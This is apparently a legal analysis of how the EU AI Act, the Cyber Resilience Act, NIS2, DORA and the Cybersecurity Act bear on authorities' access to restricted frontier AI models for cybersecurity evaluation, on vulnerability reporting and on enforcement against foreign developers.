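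Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act covers theft and tampering, because it requires companies to secure a model with systemic risk and its infrastructure. Recital 115 mentions leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and attempts to get round safety measures. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must decide which attackers they are defending against, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but a company with a model they would want could hardly leave them out. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

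Using a model to attack others comes under Article 55(1)(a) and (b), the duties to evaluate a model and reduce its systemic risks. This problem overlaps with attacks on the model itself when a thief copies the weights, removes the safeguards and uses the model against hospitals. The two also overlap when a customer gets past a model's filters to carry out an attack, and the provider may then have to deal with the same weakness under both sets of duties.

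Article 15 of the AI Act also covers cybersecurity, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps run an electricity grid. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave, for example by corrupting their training data. Article 15 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, and it does not limit what a system can do to anyone else's network.

### Which AI products does the CRA cover?

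The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which are software or hardware products that companies supply commercially in the EU and that users can be expected to connect to a device or network. A product also includes any "remote data processing" it depends on. This is processing done elsewhere, by software that the manufacturer designed or had designed, that the product needs to perform one of its functions. For example, if a thermostat's owner can turn on the heating while away from home through the manufacturer's server, that server is part of the product.

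The Commission approved guidance on the CRA on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, and the Commission will formally adopt it only when all language versions are ready, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. How the guidance applies to AI is fairly clear for some products but uncertain for others.

A model that customers can reach only through an API or a website appears to be outside the CRA. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, software that runs remotely and that users merely access is not a product under the final guidance. Under the AI Act, by contrast, supplying a model through an API is enough to place it on the market. Both laws define "making available" in nearly the same words, but the CRA also requires a product. The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience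 Act)* (2026), mentioned "remote access" alongside downloads when explaining how software reaches the market. That might have supported a wider reading, but the final guidance leaves little room for one.

The answer changes if the developer also offers a phone app. The app is a product, and it can't work without the model on the developer's servers. Recital 11 of the CRA gives a very similar example, a mobile application that needs an API from the manufacturer's own service. The CRA would then cover the service that runs the model, but only to the extent that the app needs it. It would not cover the developer's whole network, so the computers that train its next model are probably outside the CRA. A restricted version such as Mythos would also stay outside if partners reached it only through an API and no app relied on it.

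If a bank builds its app on an American developer's model, the bank is the manufacturer of the app. Under recital 12 of the CRA, cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility are not part of the product. The bank would still have to consider the model when assessing the app's security risks, but the American developer would have no CRA duties for the app.

Downloadable weights are harder to classify. The CRA defines software as "computer code", and the European Commission explained in its draft that this generally means machine code or source code, both of which are sets of instructions. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so a developer could argue that they are data. Recital 17, which mentions "software and data" separately, gives this argument some support. However, developers usually publish weights together with the code that runs them, and the package looks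 much more like software. It would be odd if the CRA covered the short program that loads a model but not the numbers that determine its behaviour, since an attacker could hide a backdoor in either.

Even if weights are software, the CRA covers them only if the developer supplies them commercially. Under recital 18, free and open-source software is not commercial if its manufacturer makes no money from it, so a university that publishes a model for free would normally be outside the CRA. It is less clear whether the CRA covers weights that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid hosting service, because recital 15 treats some plans to earn money from other services as commercial.

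The CRA's definition of open-source software requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Some developers publish model weights under licences that restrict what people may do with them, and these developers probably can't rely on the open-source rules. Supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity.

A coding application that programmers install on their computers is the easiest case, because it is plainly a product. If the manufacturer developed the model that the application uses, the model is either a component of the application or, if it runs on the manufacturer's servers, part of the application's remote data processing. If another company's model runs inside the application, the manufacturer must take care that the model doesn't weaken the application's security.

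If the application opens a downloaded file that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and sends the programmer's passwords to a stranger, the product has a weakness that the manufacturer should have protected the user against. If the programmer instead asks the application to write ransomware and it does, the product may still be secure in the CRA's sense. The relevant rule is then Article 55 of the AI Act, provided the model poses systemic risk.

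The Commission has not yet explained how the two laws apply to a product like this. Its draft guidance listed the overlap with the AI Act as a possible subject for further guidance, and the final version did not resolve it.

### What can CRA authorities demand?

National market surveillance authorities enforce the CRA, while only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for model providers. A German or French authority could therefore investigate the coding application without asking the Commission first.

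Under Article 53 of the CRA, an authority can obtain the data, including internal documents, that it needs to assess how a company designed, developed and produced a product and how it handles vulnerabilities. The authority must give reasons for its request. A company that refuses can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under Article 54 of the CRA, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a product presents a significant cybersecurity risk must evaluate whether the product complies with the CRA, and the company must cooperate. If the product does not comply, the authority can order the company to fix it, withdraw it or recall it. Article 52 lets the authority ask ENISA for an analysis to support the evaluation. Article 52 also applies the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets authorities buy products under a false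 identity, take them apart, and require access to embedded software if they need it to check compliance.

These powers could give a national authority narrow but real evaluation access. Its testers could give the coding application thousands of files designed to make it leak passwords, measure how often it does, and demand the company's own results from similar tests. If the application relies on a model on the company's servers, they could probably ask to test that part too. ENISA might take part in such an evaluation, whereas under the AI Act the Commission would have to appoint it as an expert first.

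However, the authority can demand data under Article 53 only to assess the product against the CRA's security requirements. If it asks whether the model could shut down a power station, the company can answer that this has nothing to do with the security of its application. The authority also couldn't use the access to look for flaws in the national grid.

Article 57 of the CRA arguably supports a wider reading. An authority must act even on a product that complies with the CRA if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers, for example, the services of essential organisations. The CRA defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and doesn't limit this to incidents that affect the product's own users. An application that helps criminals disrupt hospitals might seem to fit.

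This reading is probably too broad. Article 1 of the CRA describes rules "to ensure the cybersecurity of such products", not the security of everyone they might be used against. This reading would also cover the attack tools that security firms use to test their clients' networks. Even if a court accepted it, the authority could only order the company to change the application or take it off the market, not to share the model with a hospital.

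None of these powers applies until 11 December 2027, but the duty to report flaws already does.

### Who has to report a flaw?

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products, meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. They must report it to both ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the EU country where the company makes most of its product security decisions.

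The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its updates. The duty covers products already on the market. ENISA's reporting platform, which opened the day the duty began, does not record when a company learned of an exploited flaw, so companies need their own evidence that they met the deadline, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

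These rules have a surprising result for a model that is good at finding flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026). Suppose a developer's model finds 5,000 confirmed flaws in other companies' browsers, routers and factory controllers, with no sign that criminals know about any of them.

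Article 14 does not require the developer to report any of these flaws, because the developer did not manufacture the products and nobody has maliciously exploited the flaws. Recital 68 adds that flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. If the developer told the router manufacturer about a flaw, the manufacturer would have to notify ENISA only if it learned that attackers were exploiting the flaw. ENISA could therefore remain unaware of all 5,000 flaws.

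There are several situations in which somebody would have a duty:

- **A flaw in a shared component.** Suppose 12 of the flaws are in open-source code that the developer also uses in its own desktop application. From December 2027, Article 13(6) will require it to tell the people who maintain that code, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it need not tell maintainers who it can confirm already know. Article 13(6) does not require a report to ENISA.
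- **An attack on the developer's own application.** If criminals exploit one of those 12 flaws in the desktop application, the developer has 24 hours to warn ENISA and the CSIRT. If they exploit the same flaw only in another company's product, the developer may report it but doesn't have to.
- **An attack on someone else's product.** The developer may notice in its records that a customer is using its model to break into a certain router. The router manufacturer must report the exploitation once it becomes aware of it, but the CRA doesn't require the AI developer to alert anyone. Article 15 of the CRA provides for voluntary reports, and a CSIRT that receives one about an exploited flaw must inform the manufacturer. The AI developer may separately have to report a serious incident under the AI Act if the attack causes enough harm.

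The most worrying case may be the theft of the list itself, because a thief could do great damage with details of 5,000 unrepaired flaws. The theft would not obviously be a severe incident under the CRA, since the flaws are in other companies' products. The developer would have to report it under Article 14 only if the break-in also endangered the security of one of its own products.

The European Commission's Action Plan proposes adapting the EU's vulnerability database and the reporting platform to AI-assisted discovery. The Commission also wants governments to update their policies on coordinated disclosure, which means telling a manufacturer about a flaw privately before making it public. ENISA is to explore how AI companies could share more information about threats. These measures could help ENISA handle a large number of reports, but they would not oblige the developer in this example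 to send any.

### How does Article 12 connect the two laws?

Under Article 12 of the CRA, if a product is also a high-risk AI system and meets the CRA's essential security requirements, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer must demonstrate this in the product's EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for compliance. The manufacturer must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

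The manufacturer of a product that uses AI to control part of an electricity grid would assess both ordinary weaknesses, such as a poor login system, and weaknesses specific to AI, such as corrupted training data. It would normally follow the AI Act's assessment procedure, though the CRA keeps its own procedure for some security-sensitive products. The AI Act's market surveillance authorities would supervise the product under both laws.

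Article 12 contains no similar rule for general-purpose models. Proving that a coding application is secure under the CRA does not show that its developer protects the model's weights as Article 55(1)(d) requires. The developer also cannot answer a CRA authority's question just by pointing out that it follows the Code of Practice. Much of the evidence may be useful for both purposes, but the developer has to satisfy the Commission about the model and national authorities about the application.

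### Are the two laws enough?

Spanou's claim is reasonable for a company that sells a frontier model inside its own application. Once both laws fully apply, the company will have to protect the weights, limit the model's systemic risks and keep the application secure. But a model below the systemic-risk class that customers reach only through an API will have much less protection. Article 55(1)(d) doesn't apply to it and, without an app, the CRA probably doesn't either.

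At the May hearing, Leila Chaibi, a French MEP, questioned whether EU law could deal with open-source models that developers, including some in China, might release within six to twelve months. Once the weights of such a model are public, the Code no longer requires its developer to keep them secret, and users can try to remove the safeguards. The CRA might cover the files, but nothing in it would retrieve copies already downloaded.

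Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member, wanted the CRA to apply sooner, and her Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis argued that most of the risk comes from old software. The CRA's main security requirements cover products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A factory could therefore keep using a 2020 controller with flaws that Mythos finds in minutes, and the CRA would not require the manufacturer to fix them.

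The European Commission was more careful in July, when it wrote that the EU's cybersecurity laws as a whole are robust to new threats "if implemented effectively". Spanou had already accepted that negotiations on a revised Cybersecurity Act could reveal gaps related to AI.

The main gap on model access is that the CRA puts pressure on the companies that must repair flaws but not on those whose models find them. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to test their products regularly and effectively, and Addleshaw Goddard reports that they must keep reviewing whether new threats call for different tests. A maker of home routers might reasonably conclude that it now needs a model as good as the ones attackers may soon have. If the model's developer refuses access, nothing in the CRA or the AI Act entitles the manufacturer to use the model, though it must still keep its routers secure.

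## Can NIS2, DORA or the Cybersecurity Act be used to obtain access?

A hospital or bank that wants a restricted model is in much the same position as the router manufacturer. NIS2 and DORA require it to defend itself against attackers who may have such a model, but neither law requires a developer to supply one. Both let authorities inspect some technology companies, including foreign ones, and officials could use these powers to test parts of a model's security. DORA goes further than NIS2 by requiring banks to write inspection rights into their contracts with important suppliers. The Cybersecurity Act gives ENISA no power to order a developer to share its model.

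### Does NIS2 cover AI developers?

NIS2 (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) mainly applies to medium-sized and large organisations of the types listed in its two annexes, if they provide services or carry out activities in the EU. Neither annex lists AI development, so an AI developer is covered only if it also fits one of the listed types.

If NIS2 covers an AI developer, it most likely does so as a cloud computing provider. NIS2 defines cloud computing as a digital service that offers on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A developer that sells API access fits this description fairly well, because it runs its model on many shared processors and gives each customer as much capacity as the customer needs. The developer could argue that its customers buy answers and never administer the computers that produce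 them. This argument is reasonable for a simple chatbot but weaker for a platform where businesses store files, adjust models and run their own software. Authorities in different countries might disagree.

A developer might also count as a managed security service provider, a company that helps customers manage cybersecurity risk by assisting with their systems or running them. Supplying a model for the customer's own staff to use is probably not enough, but the description would fit much better if the developer itself ran the model on the customer's network. A developer that offered to scan European software to avoid handing over its model might therefore become subject to NIS2.

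NIS2 also lists research organisations, which it defines as bodies whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. An AI laboratory might fit this definition, though one with millions of paying customers could argue that its primary goal is to sell a service. Even if the definition applied, only a member state where the laboratory has an establishment would have jurisdiction over it, so a laboratory with no establishment in the EU would fall outside every member state's jurisdiction.

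Article 26 closes this gap for cloud and managed service providers. A foreign provider that offers services in the EU without an establishment there must appoint a representative in one of the member states it serves, and that state then has jurisdiction. If it does not appoint one, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it.

A cloud provider with offices in the EU is normally supervised by the EU country where it takes most of its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the EU, the EU country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations supervises it instead. Ireland would therefore supervise an American developer that takes these decisions in San Francisco but runs its European security operations from Dublin. Germany's BSI would have to ask the Irish authority for help, and the Irish authority could refuse only on limited grounds, such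 as the request being disproportionate.

### What can a NIS2 authority demand?

Under NIS2, large cloud and managed service providers count as "essential" entities. Article 32 lets authorities inspect their premises, carry out random checks, order security audits, scan their systems for weaknesses and request data and documents. Research organisations normally count as "important" entities. Article 33 gives authorities similar powers over them, but authorities use these only after some indication of a breach of the directive.

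An authority requesting data must state its purpose, and the data must be necessary for its supervisory tasks. Those tasks are mainly to check that the company manages risks to its own systems and reports serious incidents. An authority could argue that a model's weights are data it can request, and Article 6 gives this some support because it counts stored digital data as part of a company's network and information systems. But inspectors have little need for a copy of the weights, though they may need to know where the weights are, who can copy them and whether anyone has tried.

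Running the model is easier to justify. If the model is the service, a security test might include sending it thousands of requests to see whether it reveals one customer's files to another. As under the CRA, this evaluation access would be limited to the security of the company's own service.

Article 21 requires companies to limit the effects of incidents on their customers "and on other services". Because the same sentence begins with risks to the systems that the company itself uses, the phrase more naturally refers to damage that spreads when those systems fail, for example when a cloud outage also shuts down a hospital's booking system. An authority could still argue for a wider test, in which a waterworks is another service and the developer must stop customers from using its model to attack one.

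Authorities can give companies binding instructions and fine them. For essential entities, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a company to warn its customers about a significant cyber threat and tell them how to protect themselves. A developer could comply by sending the warning, without giving any customer access to a model.

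### Duties and help for the users of technology

Most NIS2 duties fall on organisations that use technology. A power company, for example, must manage the security of its supply chain and consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. It must also take account of the state of the art and the cost of its security measures. As AI becomes a normal way to find flaws, authorities may expect large operators to use it. The European Commission already wants critical organisations to start using available AI, including open-source models, to detect vulnerabilities. But if an authority finds a power company's defences inadequate, it can order only the power company to improve them.

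Article 22 of NIS2 lets member states, the Commission and ENISA jointly assess the risks in critical supply chains. They could use it to study Europe's dependence on a few American AI companies. Organisations covered by the directive would have to take the results into account, but the AI companies could still refuse to sell to them.

Defenders may get more from Article 11 of NIS2. If an essential or important entity asks, a national CSIRT must scan that entity's systems for vulnerabilities that could have a significant impact. A CSIRT with a powerful model could do this for many hospitals, so the hospitals would not each need their own access. Governments must ensure that their CSIRTs have the technical capabilities for such work, but developers have no duty to help. The CSIRT would have to obtain the model by agreement, on terms that let it scan other organisations' systems.

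### Inspection rights in a bank's contracts

DORA relies heavily on contracts to control technology suppliers. Under Article 28, a bank remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses outside technology, and Article 30 lists terms that its contracts must contain. Every supplier must agree to cooperate fully with the bank's supervisors. If the service supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit".

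These rights are broader than anything in NIS2, and they bind any foreign developer that signs the contract. Suppose a Spanish bank uses an American developer's public model to spot fraudulent payments. The bank or its supervisor could examine how the developer runs and protects the service, and could probably also test whether criminals can trick the model into approving a payment.

A demand for the weights would be much harder to defend. Under Article 30, inspection is part of the bank's right to monitor the supplier's performance, and the bank can check whether a fraud detector works without having the weights. The contract must also allow the parties to agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. A developer could use this term to offer an independent audit report instead.

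A bank's contract covers only the service it has bought. DORA has no equivalent of the Commission's broad definition of a single model under the AI Act, so a bank that pays for the public version of a model has no right under DORA to inspect or use the restricted version.

DORA offers more help to a bank that already has a restricted model. If the model supports a critical or important function, the contract must include a transition period during which the developer continues the service while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. A single scan of old code might not meet that condition. If it is met and the developer drops the bank from its access programme, the bank could use this term to keep the model temporarily. This is the closest DORA comes to a right to defensive access, but it applies only where the developer has already agreed to supply the model.

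The same rules could discourage developers from supplying banks. A company that guards a dangerous model closely may not want to give dozens of banks unrestricted inspection rights. Banks can't waive these rights for critical or important functions, so a bank might have to turn down a model that the developer was willing to supply without them.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

Article 31 of DORA also lets the EU directly supervise the most important technology suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly designate critical suppliers. They consider how many financial firms depend on the supplier and for what, how important those firms are, what would happen if the supplier failed, and how easily firms could replace it. One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's Lead Overseer.

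The authorities designated the current critical suppliers in November 2025, after collecting data from financial firms' registers of technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist model developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the system. There is no timetable for designating them, but a supplier that applies must receive a decision within six months.

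DORA's criteria for designating critical suppliers are of little help in getting early access to a model, because they depend on how much financial firms already rely on a supplier. European banks cannot rely on a model they cannot use, so a developer could become a critical supplier because of its public models, but hardly because of one it withholds.

A Lead Overseer can demand information, examine records, summon company representatives and inspect premises. If a supplier still has not complied after at least 30 days, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could owe €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

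Inspections cover systems and data "used for, or contributing to" services for financial firms. That would include the servers that run a model used by banks, and probably the stored weights, at least so that inspectors could check how well the company protects them. An inspection might also cover a restricted model if the developer used it to guard the systems that run the banks' service. But the overseer's task is to assess the risks that a supplier poses to financial firms, so the overseer would struggle to justify testing whether the model could attack a power grid.

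The overseer can also make recommendations, including on the terms on which a supplier serves financial firms. It might recommend that a developer give six months' notice before withdrawing a model, to prevent many banks from losing the same service at once. A supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why within 60 days, and the overseer must publicly identify it if the explanation is inadequate. The daily penalties do not apply to recommendations. As a last resort, supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat may worry a company that earns a lot from banks, but carrying it out would reduce the banks' access.

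### Models that run on someone else's cloud

Some designated cloud companies belong to groups that develop AI models. If Google Cloud sells banks access to Google's own Gemini models, the overseer can probably treat those models as part of Google Cloud's service. But cloud companies also host other developers' models.

Suppose a bank uses an Anthropic model through a designated cloud company. The overseer could inspect the servers that run the model and ask for the cloud company's contract with Anthropic. If the overseer had a lawful reason to inspect the stored weights, the cloud company probably couldn't refuse just because the contract forbade it. The inspection would still have to concern the cloud company's service to financial firms, and the overseer would have no direct power over Anthropic. The inspection powers would not cover a model that a developer was still training on rented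 servers, because no bank would be using it yet.

### Inspections outside the EU

A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated, or financial firms may no longer use its services. The overseer must try to get what it needs from that subsidiary or from the supplier's premises in the EU before it inspects premises outside the EU.

If this is not enough, Article 36 allows an inspection abroad under four conditions:

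- The overseer considers the inspection necessary for its duties.
- The inspection relates directly to services for financial firms in the EU.
- The supplier consents.
- The overseer has notified the foreign authority, which has not objected.

Inspectors may then enter the premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk. Unlike in the EU, they may not seal rooms or summon company representatives.

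An American developer could therefore prevent an inspection in California by withholding its consent. The overseer would have to rely on the information it already had, and could take the lack of an inspection into account in its recommendations. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

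### What ENISA can do

Under the Cybersecurity Act, ENISA advises and supports others. In July 2026, for example, it issued recommendations on frontier AI for national authorities, defenders and service providers (ENISA, 2026). Under NIS2 it maintains the European vulnerability database and a register of cloud and other digital companies, and helps governments develop their CSIRTs. Under DORA it can give the Lead Overseers technical advice and attends the Oversight Forum that supports them as an observer. None of these tasks lets it order a developer to open a model.

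ENISA also prepares cybersecurity certification schemes. A developer that wants a certificate has to let assessors examine its product, so certification could provide some evaluation access, but the developer decides whether to apply. Article 24 of NIS2 lets governments require organisations such as hospitals to use certified products or services, which would put pressure only on developers that want those organisations as customers. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a proposal to replace the present Act, describes implementation of the certification framework as stalled and would keep certification voluntary.

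The Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 helps member states prepare for, detect and respond to large cyber incidents. They can draw on trusted private security companies through the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The European Commission also encourages governments to use the Reserve for vulnerability scanning and automated attack tests. A company in the Reserve that already had access to a frontier model might use it for this work if the developer's terms allowed, but the Act does not require the developer to provide that access.

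ENISA also plans a pilot campaign to strengthen open-source software used in critical infrastructure. Governments, companies and other sponsors can offer staff, AI models or tools to the people who maintain this software. Sponsorship is voluntary, so an AI developer could decline to take part.

### A bank asks its supervisor for help

Suppose an Italian bank wants to check its payment software with a restricted American model. The developer refuses without giving a reason, and the bank turns to its supervisor.

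If a developer refuses to supply its restricted model to a bank that uses its public model to detect fraud, the bank's supervisor would use DORA, which replaces the equivalent duties and supervision in NIS2 for banks. The supervisor would first look for a contract, but the bank has none for the restricted model and therefore has no right to inspect it. The supervisor can inspect the fraud-detection service, but it can't use that inspection to examine the restricted model.

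The supervisor has much more power over the bank. It can ask how quickly the bank repairs flaws and how it would cope if criminals obtained a similar model, and it can require improvements. The bank may have to do this extra work and still not get access to the model.

The supervisor could also contact the European Supervisory Authorities, but they have no oversight powers over the developer because they have not designated it as a critical supplier. If they had, the Lead Overseer might ask how the developer chooses its financial customers, provided the Overseer needed this information to assess risks to the sector. It could then recommend clearer terms, but the developer could reject the recommendation. If supervisors responded by ordering banks to stop using the public model, the Italian bank would lose its fraud checks and still not have access to the restricted model.

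The bank could ask the national CSIRT for a scan, because banking is one of the sectors that CSIRTs must cover. If the CSIRT has the restricted model and is allowed to use it to help others, the bank could get much of what it wanted. Otherwise, the CSIRT would have to use other tools. ENISA can offer guidance, but its planned testing platform will not supply the model.

The bank's best option may be to hire a security company that already has access to the model, if the developer lets that company use it for clients. If the work supports a critical or important function and the developer acts as a subcontractor, the bank must weigh the risks of relying on a subcontractor outside the EU. It must also tell its supervisor about the planned contract in good time, so the supervisor can point out missing terms before anyone signs.

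## How can the EU enforce an access order against a company abroad?

If a company in San Francisco refuses to comply with a Commission decision ordering access to its model, the Commission can fine it and, in serious cases, restrict its sales in the EU. The Commission cannot send officials to California to connect to the company's servers. How much pressure the penalties put on the company depends mostly on how much business it does in Europe.

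### How large can the fine be?

The Commission can fine a model provider that acts intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Article 101(1)(d) covers a provider that fails to give access for an Article 92 evaluation, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the provider broke any other rule. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, also describes blocking an evaluation as "finable on its own" in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

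A provider that misses the deadline in a formal decision can hardly claim it did so by accident. Negligence is more likely to matter when a provider gives access but the access is poor, for example when the connection keeps failing and the provider does nothing to repair it.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. These figures match those in Article 99(5), which covers false information given to other authorities. Article 101 has no such lower tier, so the 3% ceiling applies to a refused evaluation as well as to a breach of the systemic-risk duties.

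| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so a start-up with a powerful model and few customers could be fined more than it earns in a year. For AI systems, the Act protects smaller companies by applying the lower of the two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule for model providers.

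The law is less clear about whose turnover counts. Anthropic's Irish company is the named provider of Anthropic's models in Europe, and could argue that the 3% applies only to its own sales. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", while the new rules on AI systems expressly mention companies "forming part of the same undertaking". The Commission would probably reply that the American parent developed the model and is also a provider, or that the whole group's turnover counts, as it does in EU competition law. If the courts accepted the Irish company's argument, groups could reduce their fines by choosing a small subsidiary as provider, which would not fit well with the requirement that fines be dissuasive.

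When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as the provider's commitments under the Code of Practice, and the fine must be proportionate. A company that refuses even an API connection for a year should expect a much larger fine than one that offers the connection immediately but disputes access to the weights for a month.

### Can the Commission charge a company for every day it refuses?

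A company with €20 billion in turnover might accept a €600 million fine rather than give EU officials access to its weights. Regulators often address this by imposing a penalty for each day the company refuses. DORA allows daily penalties for up to six months, and the Digital Services Act allows them at up to 5% of average daily turnover with no such time limit.

The Commission probably cannot impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 authorises "fines" and mentions a "periodic penalty payment" only in the sentence on how to set the amount. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 refers to these payments several times in its rules on time limits. Neither text explains what such a payment could compel, how high it could be or when it would start. The Commission's lawyers could argue that the regulation's references would be pointless without this power, but a penalty needs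 a clear basis in law, and the Commission cannot create one through an implementing regulation.

The Digital Omnibus further weakens the Commission's argument. In July 2026 it added Article 75c, which lists seven things that the daily penalties for AI systems can enforce. The legislators could have amended Article 101 in the same way but did not.

At the 5% ceiling that applies to AI systems, the company with €20 billion in turnover would owe about €2.7 million a day. Those payments would take 219 days to reach the maximum fine of €600 million. The lack of a power to impose daily payments therefore matters most when a company is prepared to refuse for a long time, because once it has paid the maximum fine, further refusal costs it nothing extra.

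The Commission could respond with a second access decision and fine the company again if it refused that one too. The company would invoke the EU Charter's ban on punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The Commission would answer that refusing a new order is new conduct. That argument seems reasonable if the second order concerns a new version of the model or a new risk, but less convincing if the Commission has only changed the date. Each fine would also need its own proceedings.

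The AI Office may be able to charge the company daily penalties if it refuses an Article 75a order for access to its chatbot. The office could not use such an order to collect a debt or to force an evaluation under the rules for AI models.

### From refusal to fine

The Commission may investigate before it formally opens proceedings. Once they are open, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply must be in writing and no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Implementing Regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

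After receiving the findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets blacked out. A few lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can normally see the other documents in full, but they may not tell the provider what the documents contain. Internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel are not disclosed. As a result, the engineers who know a model best may be unable to check some of the evidence about it.

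In October, the Commission published similar draft rules for AI systems, which it planned to adopt by the end of the year (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

These restrictions should matter less when a provider has refused all access, because the main evidence is the Commission's decision, its deadline and the lack of a working connection. Proceedings could then be fairly quick. If the provider has given partial access, the two sides may argue for months about whether the missing parts "materially impede" the evaluation.

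The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it ends. If a provider refuses access from March 2027 until March 2028, the Commission could fine it until March 2033. Any step in the investigation, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, but the Commission must impose the fine within ten years, in this case by March 2038. Time when the EU courts are reviewing the decision does not count.

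A provider can challenge the fine before the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A challenge does not automatically suspend it, but in competition cases companies can usually give the Commission a bank guarantee and wait for the judgment before paying.

Such cases can take more than 15 years. The Commission first fined a group of airlines for fixing air cargo prices in November 2010, but the General Court annulled that decision because its reasoning was contradictory. The Commission adopted a new decision in 2017, and the last appeals ended in February 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Airfreight cartel*, 2026). Air France-KLM planned to pay its fine, €368 million with interest, the following month (RTTNews, *Air France-KLM To Pay EUR 368 Mln*).

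An access case should not take 15 years, because a refusal to open an API involves far less evidence than an airline cartel. But even two years would be too long for the evaluation, because the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The access order stays in force while the company fights the fine, unless a court suspends the order. If the company would rather risk the fine than obey, though, the Commission still can't test the model.

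### When can EU law apply to conduct abroad?

A provider may object that it developed the model in America, stores it there and decided there to refuse access. EU courts have rejected similar objections in competition law. The leading case is *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for using rebates and payments to keep computer makers from using a rival's processors. Intel argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction over Intel's agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese company, about processors for delivery in China. The Court of Justice rejected this argument, though it sent the case back to the General Court for other reasons.

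Under the "implementation test", the Commission has jurisdiction if a company carries out its conduct in the EU, even if it planned the conduct elsewhere. Under the "qualified effects test", the Commission also has jurisdiction if the conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Intel's agreements with Lenovo met the second test because they were part of a wider strategy to keep laptops with its rival's processors off the market, including in Europe. The Court considered Intel's conduct as a whole, because a company could otherwise escape EU law by dividing one strategy into small parts.

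In the cargo case, the airlines argued that the effects test only shows whether international law allows the EU to act, and that EU law also requires implementation in Europe (Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call*). Almost all the sales in question had taken place outside the European Economic Area. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2026 that either test is enough.

A developer that sells its model to customers in Germany would struggle to argue that the EU lacks jurisdiction, because the access order concerns a model the developer supplies in the EU.

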